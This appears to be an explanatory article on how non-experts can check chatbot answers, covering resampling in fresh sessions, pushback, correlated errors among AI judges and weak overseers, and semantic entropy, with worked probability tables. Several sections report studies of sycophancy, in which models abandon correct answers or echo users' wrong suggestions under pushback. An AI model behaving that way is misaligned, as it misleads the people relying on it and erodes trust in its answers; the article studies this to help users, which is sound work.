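# How non-experts can check AI answers without arguing with the model

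## What it takes to check an answer you could not have produced

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are AI systems that produce text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text before it. People ask them about drug doses, tenancy law or statistics because they don't know the answers, which also makes it hard for them to judge the replies. A specialist can compare a reply with what they already know, but a non-expert has to rely on the reply itself, further questions in the same chat, other sessions or models, and whatever they can check in the outside world.

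A weak overseer, meaning any person or system that must judge the work of a more capable one, is in the same position. Examples include a manager who approves code she cannot read and a small model that monitors a larger one. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses chess engines as its plainest case. No human can say with authority whether an engine evaluated a particular position correctly, even though anyone can see who won the game.

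Reading an answer closely is a limited check, because a fluent answer can be false. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 1,042 questions to 15 models without web access. On questions that called for a written answer, the models that gave more relevant answers tended to be less correct (a rank correlation of −0.46, which is weak evidence with only 15 models). Users still seem to rely on quality to spot errors. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed chatbot users in German-speaking countries. Of those who had noticed a false answer, 58% named poor content as the main sign, which a well-made false answer would not show. Of the users surveyed, 14% could not tell whether they had ever received a false answer.

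Talking with the chatbot does not necessarily help either. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used two-option puzzles so hard that students in a trial run got 47% right, about the same as guessing. Participants discussed some of these puzzles with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer, and they were not allowed to look anything up. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each discussion, people went along with a consistently accurate chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they went along with the inaccurate chatbot at least as often as the accurate one (48% versus 38%), so they needed information from outside the conversation to tell the two apart.

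### How a language model answers

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned" to explain how a model generates text. The next word could be "right", "around" or "back", and the trained model assigns a probability to each candidate. The software draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next piece, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Drawing from the candidates in this way is called sampling, and it is the main reason the same question can get different answers.

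A model's answers can vary even with the randomness turned off. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test at "temperature zero", a setting at which the software always takes the most probable piece. A thousand identical requests for information about the physicist Richard Feynman produced 80 different texts. All thousand answers matched for the first 102 pieces, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because of rounding. The number of requests a server handles at once affects the order in which it adds numbers, which can change the last decimals and therefore which of two almost equally probable pieces the software picks. Both versions are true, since Queens is part of New York City. Such differences in wording are normal and are little guide to accuracy, so a checker looks for differences in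 substance.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Kalai and colleagues blame this guessing on the way developers grade models. Most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a blank or wrong one, so a guess can gain marks but never lose any. When repeated answers differ this much, a reader can tell that the model is guessing. But repeated answers can also agree on a wrong answer as strongly as on a right one, as Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*.

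The probabilities also depend on the context, which is all the text available to the model when it answers. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the far larger body of text used in training. In a chat, the context includes the user's earlier messages and the model's own replies, so a wrong figure in the first reply can affect the second. Accuracy and recall also fall as the context grows, which makes long conversations less reliable.

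Many of the checks therefore need a fresh context, meaning a new session that contains nothing from the earlier conversation, the first answer or stored memories of the user. Clicking "new chat" may not provide this, because a new conversation can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. If someone told the chatbot last week about a suspected thyroid problem, the new session may still include that suspicion. A temporary chat can use stored memories too. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, users can avoid this by choosing "Unpersonalized" before they send the first message, because the setting locks once the conversation starts.

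### Challenging an answer and testing it

Challenging a doubtful answer with "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong" is usually called pushback. It adds only the user's doubt to the context, and models tend to agree with what the user says or seems to want, which is known as sycophancy. If a chatbot says two medicines are safe to take together, then apologises and calls them dangerous after pushback, the user has no better reason than before to believe either answer.

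A test is a procedure whose result is likely to come out differently if the answer is wrong than if it is right. Someone without expertise can run several:

- In resampling, the user puts the same question to the same model several times in fresh contexts and compares the answers.
- In a review, another session or another model receives the answer and looks for mistakes in it.
- In an independent rederivation, the user has the result worked out again by a route that makes no use of the first answer.
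- In a consistency probe, the user asks related questions whose answers must satisfy a known rule if all of them are true; in an example from Fluri and colleagues, Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup cannot exceed its chance of surviving the group stage.
- In a test against the world, the user asks what else would have to be true, or where the claim comes from, and looks it up outside the chat.

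### How to score a check

A check either flags an answer as doubtful or lets it pass. Its detection rate is the share of wrong answers it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of right answers it flags. Neither rate is very useful alone, because a user who distrusts every answer has a detection rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%, and so can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

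Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers wrong, and a check has a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. An error rate of 10% is realistic for a good model on a specialist subject. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model Manrique and colleagues tested, missed 9.5% of their multiple-choice questions. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong, and the check flags 60 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 right answers.

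| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Right answers | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Of the 150 flagged answers, 60 (40%) are wrong, compared with 40 (4.7%) of the 850 that passed. A flag is therefore a reason to look further, though a flagged answer is still more likely to be right than wrong. A pass lowers the risk of error from 10% to 4.7%, which may be acceptable for choosing a recipe but too high for choosing a dose.

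In symbols, with e for the model's error rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate:

chance that a flagged answer is wrong = e·d / (e·d + (1 − e)·f)

chance that a passed answer is wrong = e·(1 − d) / (e·(1 − d) + (1 − e)·(1 − f))

The model's error rate matters as much as the quality of the check. The weakest model on Colombian law got 42% of the multiple-choice questions wrong. With that model, 81% of the answers the same check flagged would be wrong, but so would 24% of the answers it passed. With a model that errs 2% of the time, only 11% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

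Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 unaided readers 15 chatbot answers about complaints such as chest pain, rashes and heartburn, five of them inaccurate. Pooling their counts over all the answers gives a detection rate of 58% and a false-alarm rate of 14%, close to the rates for the check in the example. These readers did better than the puzzle-solvers who got no feedback in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, probably in part because most adults know something about heartburn and nobody was arguing with them. Detection ranged from 42% to 77% across the wrong answers. Denecke and Gabarron labelled the answers right or wrong themselves, without a clinician.

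### When the check shares the model's blind spot

Some wrong answers are harder to catch than others because whatever caused the error may also affect the check. The calculation so far ignores this difference. An unlucky draw in sampling probably won't recur, so asking again has a good chance of exposing the error. Starting a new conversation removes any misleading text that appeared in the old one. But an error learned in training persists in every new conversation, and a different model trained on similar text may make it too.

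Suppose the checker shares the misconceptions behind half of the 100 wrong answers. Those 50 look right to the checker, so it flags only 5 of them, matching its false-alarm rate of 10%. It still catches 60% of the other 50, or 30. In total it catches 35 of the 100 wrong answers, down from 60. A flagged answer is now wrong 28% of the time (35 of 125) and a passed answer 7.4% of the time (65 of 875). If the checker shared all of the misconceptions, both figures would be 10%, the rate the user started with, even though it would still flag some answers and pass others as if it were working.

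Adding a second check runs into the same limit. Suppose the first check works as in the table and passes 40 wrong answers and 810 right ones. A second check with the same two rates, failing independently of the first, would leave 16 wrong answers among 745, or 2.1%. But if those 40 got through because of a blind spot that the second check shares, it would flag 10% of both groups, or 4 wrong answers and 81 right ones. That would leave 36 wrong answers among 765, or 4.7%, the same share as before the second check.

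Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they had picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. A model acting as judge will then mark the shared mistake as correct. On the Colombian law questions, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model, although at least one of them had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

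*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measures how much evidence is lost when AI judges make the same mistakes. The judges decided which of two responses was better, and the study calculated the average correlation ρ between their errors. A panel of n judges then carries about as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and carried about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Stronger models had more correlated errors. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict and carried about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The formula does not predict how accurate a vote will be, but it shows that agreement among three chatbots can be much weaker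 evidence than agreement among three independent judges.

Different company names are therefore a poor guide to whether two AI products are independent. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better guide by estimating how differently 38 models write. For each pair, they measured how little one model's text helps to compress the other's, after adjusting for the characters each text uses. A chance-corrected measure of shared failure was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086, about half, for the least similar. Even the least similar pairs failed together more often than expected by chance.

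### The main kinds of error

How independent a check is depends on the error. A calculation slip is a mistake in a procedure that the model can often carry out correctly. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Anyone can count the letters in a second and find one D. A slip in the middle of a long tax computation is the same kind of mistake but much harder to see.

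Invented details are names, dates, quotations or references that sound right but have no basis in fact. Three popular chatbots were asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title. Models are most likely to invent details when the facts are rare. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. In the written answers on Colombian law, only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct; the rest were the wrong provision or did not exist.

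A shared misconception is the same false claim repeated by many models, and often by many people. This is the error behind the 87% figure above. Outdated facts can look like shared misconceptions, since every model whose training ended before a change may give the same old answer. One of the Colombian questions depended on a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling, and 14 of the 15 models got the question wrong.

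An answer can omit something that would have changed the reader's decision. For example, an answer about a painkiller may be accurate in every sentence but fail to mention that people with kidney disease should avoid it. A reader who checks only for false statements will miss the omission.

Some mistakes start with a false premise in the question. A user who asks what year Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize may get a year, although she won only two. Asking the same question again in a fresh context does little to remove this error, because the question still contains the premise.

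## What happens when the user pushes back

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice a landlord must give and doubts the answer, "two months." The easiest check is to type "Are you sure?" in the same chat. This works only if the model changes wrong answers much more often than right ones, so researchers measure both. The cave rate is the share of right answers that a model abandons after pushback, and the correction rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrects.

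### Where sycophancy comes from

Developers usually train a chatbot in at least three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. In instruction tuning, it learns from example requests paired with good replies. In preference training, people compare alternative replies, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. If those people like to be agreed with, the model learns to agree. Sharma and colleagues found some evidence of this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). According to Saadat and Nemzer's summary in *Certainty robustness* (2026), both human raters and the automatic scorers trained on their choices sometimes preferred a wrong but agreeable answer to a correct one.

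Preference training is probably not the main cause, though. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three small models with published intermediate versions. It tested whether the models gave up right answers under pushback, echoed the user's opinions and flattered the user. By the end of instruction tuning, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the pushback test, all three models did worst right after pre-training, before any preference training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) also found that most of the model families it traced were sycophantic before the later stages, which then raised or lowered the level.

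### How often models give way

The FlipFlop experiment (Laban and colleagues, 2023) is an early and much-cited measurement of how often models change their answers when challenged. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) reports that models in the experiment changed 46% of their answers when asked only "are you sure?", averaged over ten models and seven tasks. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) lists five challenge conditions for the experiment, so the average may cover other wordings too. Accuracy fell overall, but the 46% includes wrong answers that were corrected as well as right answers that were abandoned. The models are also three years old, so the figure may not hold for current ones.

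SycEval, a test by Fanous and colleagues (2025), counted the two kinds of flip separately. It used objections of four strengths, from a bare "I think you are wrong" to one backed by a made-up citation, and placed them either before or after the model's answer. On mathematics problems, it reported sycophancy in 61.75% of cases when the objection came before the answer and 56.52% when it came after, which suggested that timing mattered.

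Gupta and colleagues found a flaw in that comparison. At the two lowest strengths, only the objections that came first named an alternative answer. When the researchers added an alternative to the later objections, the share of replies that followed the user rose by 14 to 50 points, and in three of five tests the effect of timing reversed. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, abandoned 18.5% of its right answers after a bare objection and 43.5% after an objection that named a wrong answer. It corrected 12.1% of its wrong answers after a bare objection and 77.8% when the user named the right one. Gupta and colleagues could not afford to test leading models, so their audit does not give corrected figures for the ones SycEval used.

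Current models are much firmer on settled facts. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. They asked each question neutrally and then pushed the same wrong answer three times. For the main test, they switched off reasoning, the feature that lets many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer. By the end, the models had adopted the wrong answer on 1.3% of settled facts, 6.4% of logic puzzles in which a single clue refuted it, and 29.7% of puzzles in which the model had to combine several clues. Models rarely gave in on reasoning problems they could normally solve. On the multi-clue puzzles, they gave in on 3.5% of those they could solve and 35.5% of those they could not. When the researchers reran two of the models with reasoning at its maximum, neither gave in on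 any multi-clue puzzle.

This is only partly reassuring for a non-expert, because the models changed their answers least on facts that anyone could look up and most on problems that are hard to check. How the user argued made little difference, though plain repetition worked slightly better than fallacies or emotional appeals.

Models can also be sycophantic when giving advice. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user pressed eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, over five messages per conversation. The models gave at least one sycophantic reply in 26% to 64% of conversations. Ordinary users would probably see lower rates, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and favoured those that one of the eight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had already failed. A standing instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in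 every model, cutting GPT-6 Astra's rate from 27.4% to 3.1%, but it also made all eight more likely to ignore or dismiss the user's feelings.

The effect of a particular phrase is hard to predict. Saadat and Nemzer put 200 mathematics and reasoning questions to several models that were current in early 2026. After "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 went from 133 right answers to 67, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 131 to 132. After "You are wrong!", GPT-5.2 kept 114 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 49. Gemini 3 Pro's score changed little after either phrase. Huang and Zhang found the same unevenness in moral judgements. How far a model shifted when the user stated the opposite opinion barely predicted how far it shifted when the user only expressed doubt.

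### Expressing doubt and supplying an answer

Users who object to an answer often both say that the model is wrong and suggest what the right answer is. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested the two separately, mainly on Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model. The model answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly. Tran then continued the same conversations with different follow-up messages.

| User's follow-up | Wrong answers put right (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
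|---|---|---|
| Asks again, adding "do not change your answer unless you are sure you were wrong" | 0 | 5 |
| "Again, briefly." | 4 | 12 |
| Agrees with the answer and asks again | 2 | 8 |
| "I think that's wrong" | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and states the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

The empty challenge, "I think that's wrong", repaired 15% of the errors and destroyed 60% of the right answers. Accuracy fell from 59.5% to 30%. Supplying the right answer repaired most errors, but a user who could do that would not need the check. Wrong suggestions were about as persuasive as right ones. The model gave up 65% of its right answers when the user simply stated a wrong one, and 70% of its wrong answers when the user stated the right one. If a chatbot accepts a user's suggestion, then,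 its agreement is very little evidence that the suggestion is true. (The 15 right answers apparently lost when the user objected and gave the right answer are mostly mistakes by the automatic marking.)

Asking again once corrected none of the 81 errors, so Tran tried other ways to correct them. Repeating the request up to the fifth turn corrected two, and continuing to the tenth corrected three. Asking only the original question in a new chat corrected none. When Tran told the model it could decline to answer if it was not confident, it declined on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of those it had been getting right. About half of the answers it withdrew were therefore correct.

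A fresh chat is more likely to expose some errors in an ordinary chatbot than it was in Tran's test. Tran ran the models without random sampling, so a new chat was likely to produce the same answer again. An ordinary chatbot samples randomly, so a new chat may not repeat an error that came from an unlucky draw. But the result does show that removing the earlier conversation is not enough when the model's most probable answer is wrong. In larger sets of persistent errors from four models, a fresh chat corrected between 0% and 5%.

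New information did work. Stating the right answer repaired 75–95% of the 81 errors, depending on the wording. Tran also gave four models a single sentence from documents about the question. A sentence that contained the answer repaired 67–76% of persistent errors, compared with 2–12% for one that did not. Sentences without the answer also lowered accuracy on questions the models had been getting right, from 100% to 78% in two models, 65% in another and 30% in the last. Pasting in a passage that is on topic but lacks the answer can therefore turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

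A user may also paste in another chatbot's answer. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested something close to this in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, using probability problems chosen because the intuitive answer is wrong. They added a mistaken "my take" to each question before the model answered. A wrong number alone lowered accuracy by 11% relative to the model's usual score, and a wrong number with a fallacious argument written by the researchers lowered it by 7%. Accuracy fell most, by 34%, when the argument was a wrong solution that another model had produced. Every model was affected, and step-by-step reasoning gave no clear protection.

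These suggestions came with the question, so the experiment did not test pushback after an answer. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested counter-arguments made after the answer and found that seven leading models differed widely in how often they abandoned right answers. This depended more on which model received the argument than on which model wrote it. Someone who pastes one chatbot's wrong solution into another as their own view may easily get it confirmed, and then believe that two systems have agreed.

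### When pushback helps

The best case for pushback comes from *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026). Lee gave four small open models multiple-choice questions, took an immediate answer from each, and replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could then write freely, up to a limit, before giving a final answer.

The limit on reply length made a large difference. When Qwen3-4B could write at most 96 tokens, roughly a short paragraph, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be chance. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The short limit had mostly cut the model off before it could work through the question. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave up 59.5% of its right answers under a misleading argument, and 80.1% when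 the user also asked for a single-letter reply. Asking "Are you sure? Just yes or no" is therefore the weakest way to push back.

Whether pushback helps overall depends on the cave rate, the correction rate and how often the model was right to begin with. Write a for first-answer accuracy, c for the correction rate and k for the cave rate. A share 1 − a of the answers is wrong, and pushback repairs c of these, a gain of (1 − a)c. A share a is right, and pushback destroys k of these, a loss of ak. So:

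change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

Qwen3-4B started at 66%, which gives 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136 = 0.147 − 0.090 = 0.057, the 5.7 points that Lee measured. Pushback breaks even when the gain equals the loss:

(1 − a)c = ak, so c = a(c + k), and a = c / (c + k)

At these rates, pushback raises accuracy only if the model's initial accuracy is below 0.432 / 0.568, or 76%. Above that, it lowers accuracy because there are more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix. At 95% initial accuracy, the change would be 0.05 × 0.432 − 0.95 × 0.136, a loss of 10.8 percentage points.

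That last figure is only an illustration, since the rates may change with accuracy, as they did in Lee's data. On school science questions, where Qwen3-4B was right 85.9% of the time, it abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers and corrected 49.6% of its wrong ones.

The rule also lets readers compare studies. The table below lists Lee's results for Qwen3-4B, Tran's for Qwen2.5-7B, and Saadat and Nemzer's for the other models.

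| Model and challenge | First-answer accuracy | Cave rate | Correction rate | Change in points | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general questions, long replies | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 | 76% |
| Qwen3-4B, general questions, short replies | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 | 59% |
| Qwen3-4B, science questions, long replies | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, "I think that's wrong" | 59.5% | 59.7% | 14.8% | −29.5 | 20% |
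| GPT-5.2, "Are you sure?" | 66.5% | 54.1% | 9.0% | −33.0 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, "You are wrong!" | 65.5% | 71.0% | 15.9% | −41.0 | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, "Are you sure?" | 84.5% | 1.2% | 22.6% | +2.5 | 95% |

Pushback can help, but the same challenge can raise one model's score by a few points and halve another's. An ordinary user doesn't know any of the three numbers for their chatbot and subject.

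The challenge may also have contributed less to Lee's gain than it seems. The models had to give their first answers without writing out any reasoning, so the reply to the challenge was their first chance to do so. Lee reports no comparison with a neutral request to work through the question, which might have produced the same gain without suggesting that the answer was wrong. A chatbot that reasons before its first answer may improve less when challenged.

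The difference between Lee's results and Tran's probably has a similar explanation. Reasoning through the problem again can correct a wrong answer to many exam questions, but it doesn't help a model that has the wrong name for a river. Tran also asked for brief answers.

Both studies relied on small open models. Lee's models had at most 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and Tran's main experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion. Size seems to matter within that range. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), the smallest models had cave rates three to five times their correction rates, and the two rates were about equal in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. But the results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 show that a large commercial model can still do very badly.

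### Why a changed answer is hard to interpret

When a user pushes back and the answer changes, the user can't directly see whether it got better or worse. At Lee's rates, across 1,000 answers, Qwen3-4B would correct 147 wrong ones and abandon 90 right ones, so 62% of those changes would be improvements. If the model had started at 95% accuracy with the same rates, it would correct 22 wrong answers and abandon 129 right ones, so only 14% would be improvements. Asking GPT-5.2 "Are you sure?" led it to correct 6 wrong answers and abandon 72 right ones. Some changes also replace one wrong answer with another, which makes a change an even less reliable sign of improvement. An unchanged answer can also be wrong, since Qwen3-4B failed to correct 57% of its errors even with room to reason.

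The tone of a reply is a poor guide to whether the model has changed its answer. In most cases OLMo-2 7B, another of Lee's models, apologised or conceded and then kept its answer. It opened about 80% of its long replies with an apology or a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers.

Visible working is a better clue, though how useful it is depends on the model. Huang and Zhang had models follow two counters through many rounds of simple arithmetic and then challenged the results. Under most of the challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out a new calculation in 70–91% of its replies, and 85–94% of those replies ended on the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without any calculation. In one conversation, it had worked correctly through 54 rounds before the user disagreed. It then said it would recalculate, but showed no calculation and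 gave a new, wrong value.

But a worked solution can also be wrong. When Huang and Zhang planted a derivation with one corrupted step, Sonnet 4.6 became less willing to drop the wrong answer when challenged without an argument. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that step-by-step reasoning usually made older models less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, it raised the rate from 8% to 17% on questions the model otherwise got right. Some of the reasoning that ended in agreement contained arithmetic errors or invented facts that supported the user. A non-expert can check whether the model has given any new working, but may not be able to find a bad step in it.

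Research on self-correction helps to explain these mixed results. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues studied models that tried to improve their own reasoning without outside feedback. According to Tran's summary, the models rarely improved. Lee argues that an empty challenge can itself act as feedback if the model has room to reason, and the gains with long replies support that to some extent. Even so, "Are you sure?" contains no information about whether there is a mistake or where it is, unlike a failed calculation check or a document that contradicts the answer.

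Training a model simply to resist pushback would not solve the problem. In a test without reasoning, Lee adjusted the internal activity of Qwen3-4B until the rate at which it gave in fell from 6.1% to zero. Its correction rate also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and its accuracy did not change.

### Asking without revealing a preferred answer

A user can avoid some of this by asking a question instead of making a claim. For example, they can ask "What notice must a landlord give?" instead of writing "I'm fairly sure it's one month," which reveals the answer they expect. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment by Dubois and colleagues, *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), in which this change of framing substantially affected sycophancy. *SWAY* (2026) describes controlled experiments that found substantially more sycophancy when the user's message was not a question, and more still when it was in the first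 person. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues advise users to ask the question without giving their preferred answer.

A message phrased as a question can still express doubt, which is presumably why GPT-5.2 abandoned half of its right answers when asked "Are you sure?" With Tran's most cautious request to answer again, 5 of 119 right answers were lost, compared with 71 after the empty challenge, but none of the 81 wrong answers were corrected. Neutral wording protects right answers much better than an objection does, but it gives the model no new reason to abandon a wrong one.

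## Asking the same question again in a new conversation

The tenant who doubted "two months" could ask again in a new chat. Asking this way gives the model no sign that anyone doubts its answer, so it avoids the main harm of pushback. It is good at exposing guesses, which tend to change, but poor at exposing wrong answers the model has learned.

### How to do it

1. Write the question once, in neutral words, with every fact the answer depends on. For the tenant, that includes the country and the type of tenancy.
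2. Switch off memory and personalisation, then open a new session.
3. Paste in the question exactly as written. Leave out the first answer, any guess at the right one, and the fact that this is a check.
4. Repeat this two to four times, in a new session each time.
5. Compare what the answers mean. Numbers, dates, names and conditions matter most.

The new conversation has to leave out the first answer because models tend to copy what is already in the context. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro problems together with a wrong answer, presented as either the user's suggestion or the model's own earlier reply. The models often repeated the mistake, and performance fell by 38% on mathematics and 40% on coding. The wrong answer did not have to be tempting, since the researchers used a random whole number when a model solved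 a geometry problem on every attempt. In small open models, performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five.

If you ask a question five times in the same chat, each new reply can draw on the earlier ones. The replies may agree only because the model is repeating its earlier answers, so they aren't five separate samples.

Stored memory can have the same effect. If the tenant told the chatbot last week, "My landlord only has to give me a month," the answers in new sessions may agree because they all start from that guess. In ChatGPT, the "Unpersonalized" setting for temporary chats avoids this. The question itself should then include any stored fact the answer depends on, such as where the tenant lives.

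### Comparing meanings

"Two months" and "at least two months' notice" are the same answer for most purposes, but "two months" and "one month" are not. Researchers who need to make thousands of such comparisons often use semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the usual steps. Software draws K answers to the same question. A language model trained to judge whether one text implies another then compares them, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. The share of answers in group k is p_k, and the semantic entropy is:

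H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Suppose seven of ten answers are "two months", two are "one month" and one is "three months". With natural logarithms, the entropy is H = −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.80. H ranges from 0 when all ten answers agree to log 10, or 2.30, when all ten differ. The agreement rate, 70% here, is easier to work out by hand, but entropy also reflects how the other answers are spread. With seven matching answers, H is 0.61 if the other three match each other and 0.94 if they all differ.

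A long answer can mix right and wrong claims, so SelfCheckGPT, a method that Manakul, Liusie and Gales published in 2023, checks an answer piece by piece. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it generates several alternative answers and checks whether they support the claims in the main one. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) similarly applies semantic entropy to single claims. It draws 25 new answers and sorts each one by whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.

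If all 25 new answers contradict the claim, they form a single group and the entropy is zero, just as it would be if they all supported it. Someone doing this by hand is therefore better off counting how many answers support the claim and how many contradict it.

A claim that the other answers leave out is harder to judge, because the model may have skipped it to save space. The user can ask an open question about it in another new session. "By when must a landlord register a deposit?" is better than "Must a landlord register a deposit within 30 days?", which gives away the first answer. The user can also check the other answers for warnings that the first one left out, such as the kidney warning in the painkiller example.

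Semantic entropy has done poorly on newer models. Researchers usually score such methods by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer as more reliable than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on seven sets of questions, ranging from financial knowledge to reading handwritten cheques. Standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62. One reason is that wrong answers often agreed. Across the models in the study, all the samples fell into one group on 39% to 99% of the wrongly answered questions, depending on the set.

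This is probably due in part to how Pawar and colleagues grouped the answers. They used a numerical measure of text similarity, which can treat "15 December 2022" and "15 December 2021" as nearly the same. A variant that kept small differences in similarity instead of sorting answers into groups scored 0.75 on financial summaries and 0.77 on cheques, compared with about 0.5 for the standard method. A person comparing the answers would immediately notice the different year.

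Different answers can also all be correct. One of the questions asked how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers included 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. When answers disagree, the user should first check whether the question left out a detail that the answer depends on.

### What four matching answers are worth

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong. Half of these are inconsistent errors, and a new session repeats each of them with probability 0.3. The other half are self-consistent errors, which a new session repeats with probability 0.95. Right answers also repeat with probability 0.95, since a model sometimes slips on a question it can normally answer. The user asks four more times and trusts the answer only if all four replies match the first. The number of answers that pass is:

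right answers: 900 × 0.95⁴ = 733

inconsistent errors: 50 × 0.3⁴ = 0.4

self-consistent errors: 50 × 0.95⁴ = 40.7

About 41 of the 774 answers that pass are wrong, so the chance of error has fallen only from 10% to 5.3%. Of the remaining errors, 99% are self-consistent.

Asking more often barely changes this. Write i for the share of all answers that are inconsistent errors and s for the share that are self-consistent errors. If self-consistent errors repeat as reliably as right answers do, the chance that a fully matching answer is wrong can't fall below:

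s / (1 − i)

Here that is 0.05 / 0.95, or 5.26%. Meanwhile, each extra session adds another chance of a false alarm, because the model may answer wrongly after getting it right the first time.

| New sessions | Chance of error if all match the first answer | Chance of error if at least one differs | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8% | 45% | 5% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 36% | 10% |
| 4 | 5.3% | 26% | 19% |
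| 10 | 5.3% | 16% | 40% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first two sessions. With four, it works better to flag an answer only when at least two of the four replies differ from it. Under this rule, 79% of the flagged answers are wrong, and still only 5.7% of the rest are. A single differing reply is therefore weak evidence against an answer, and two are much stronger evidence.

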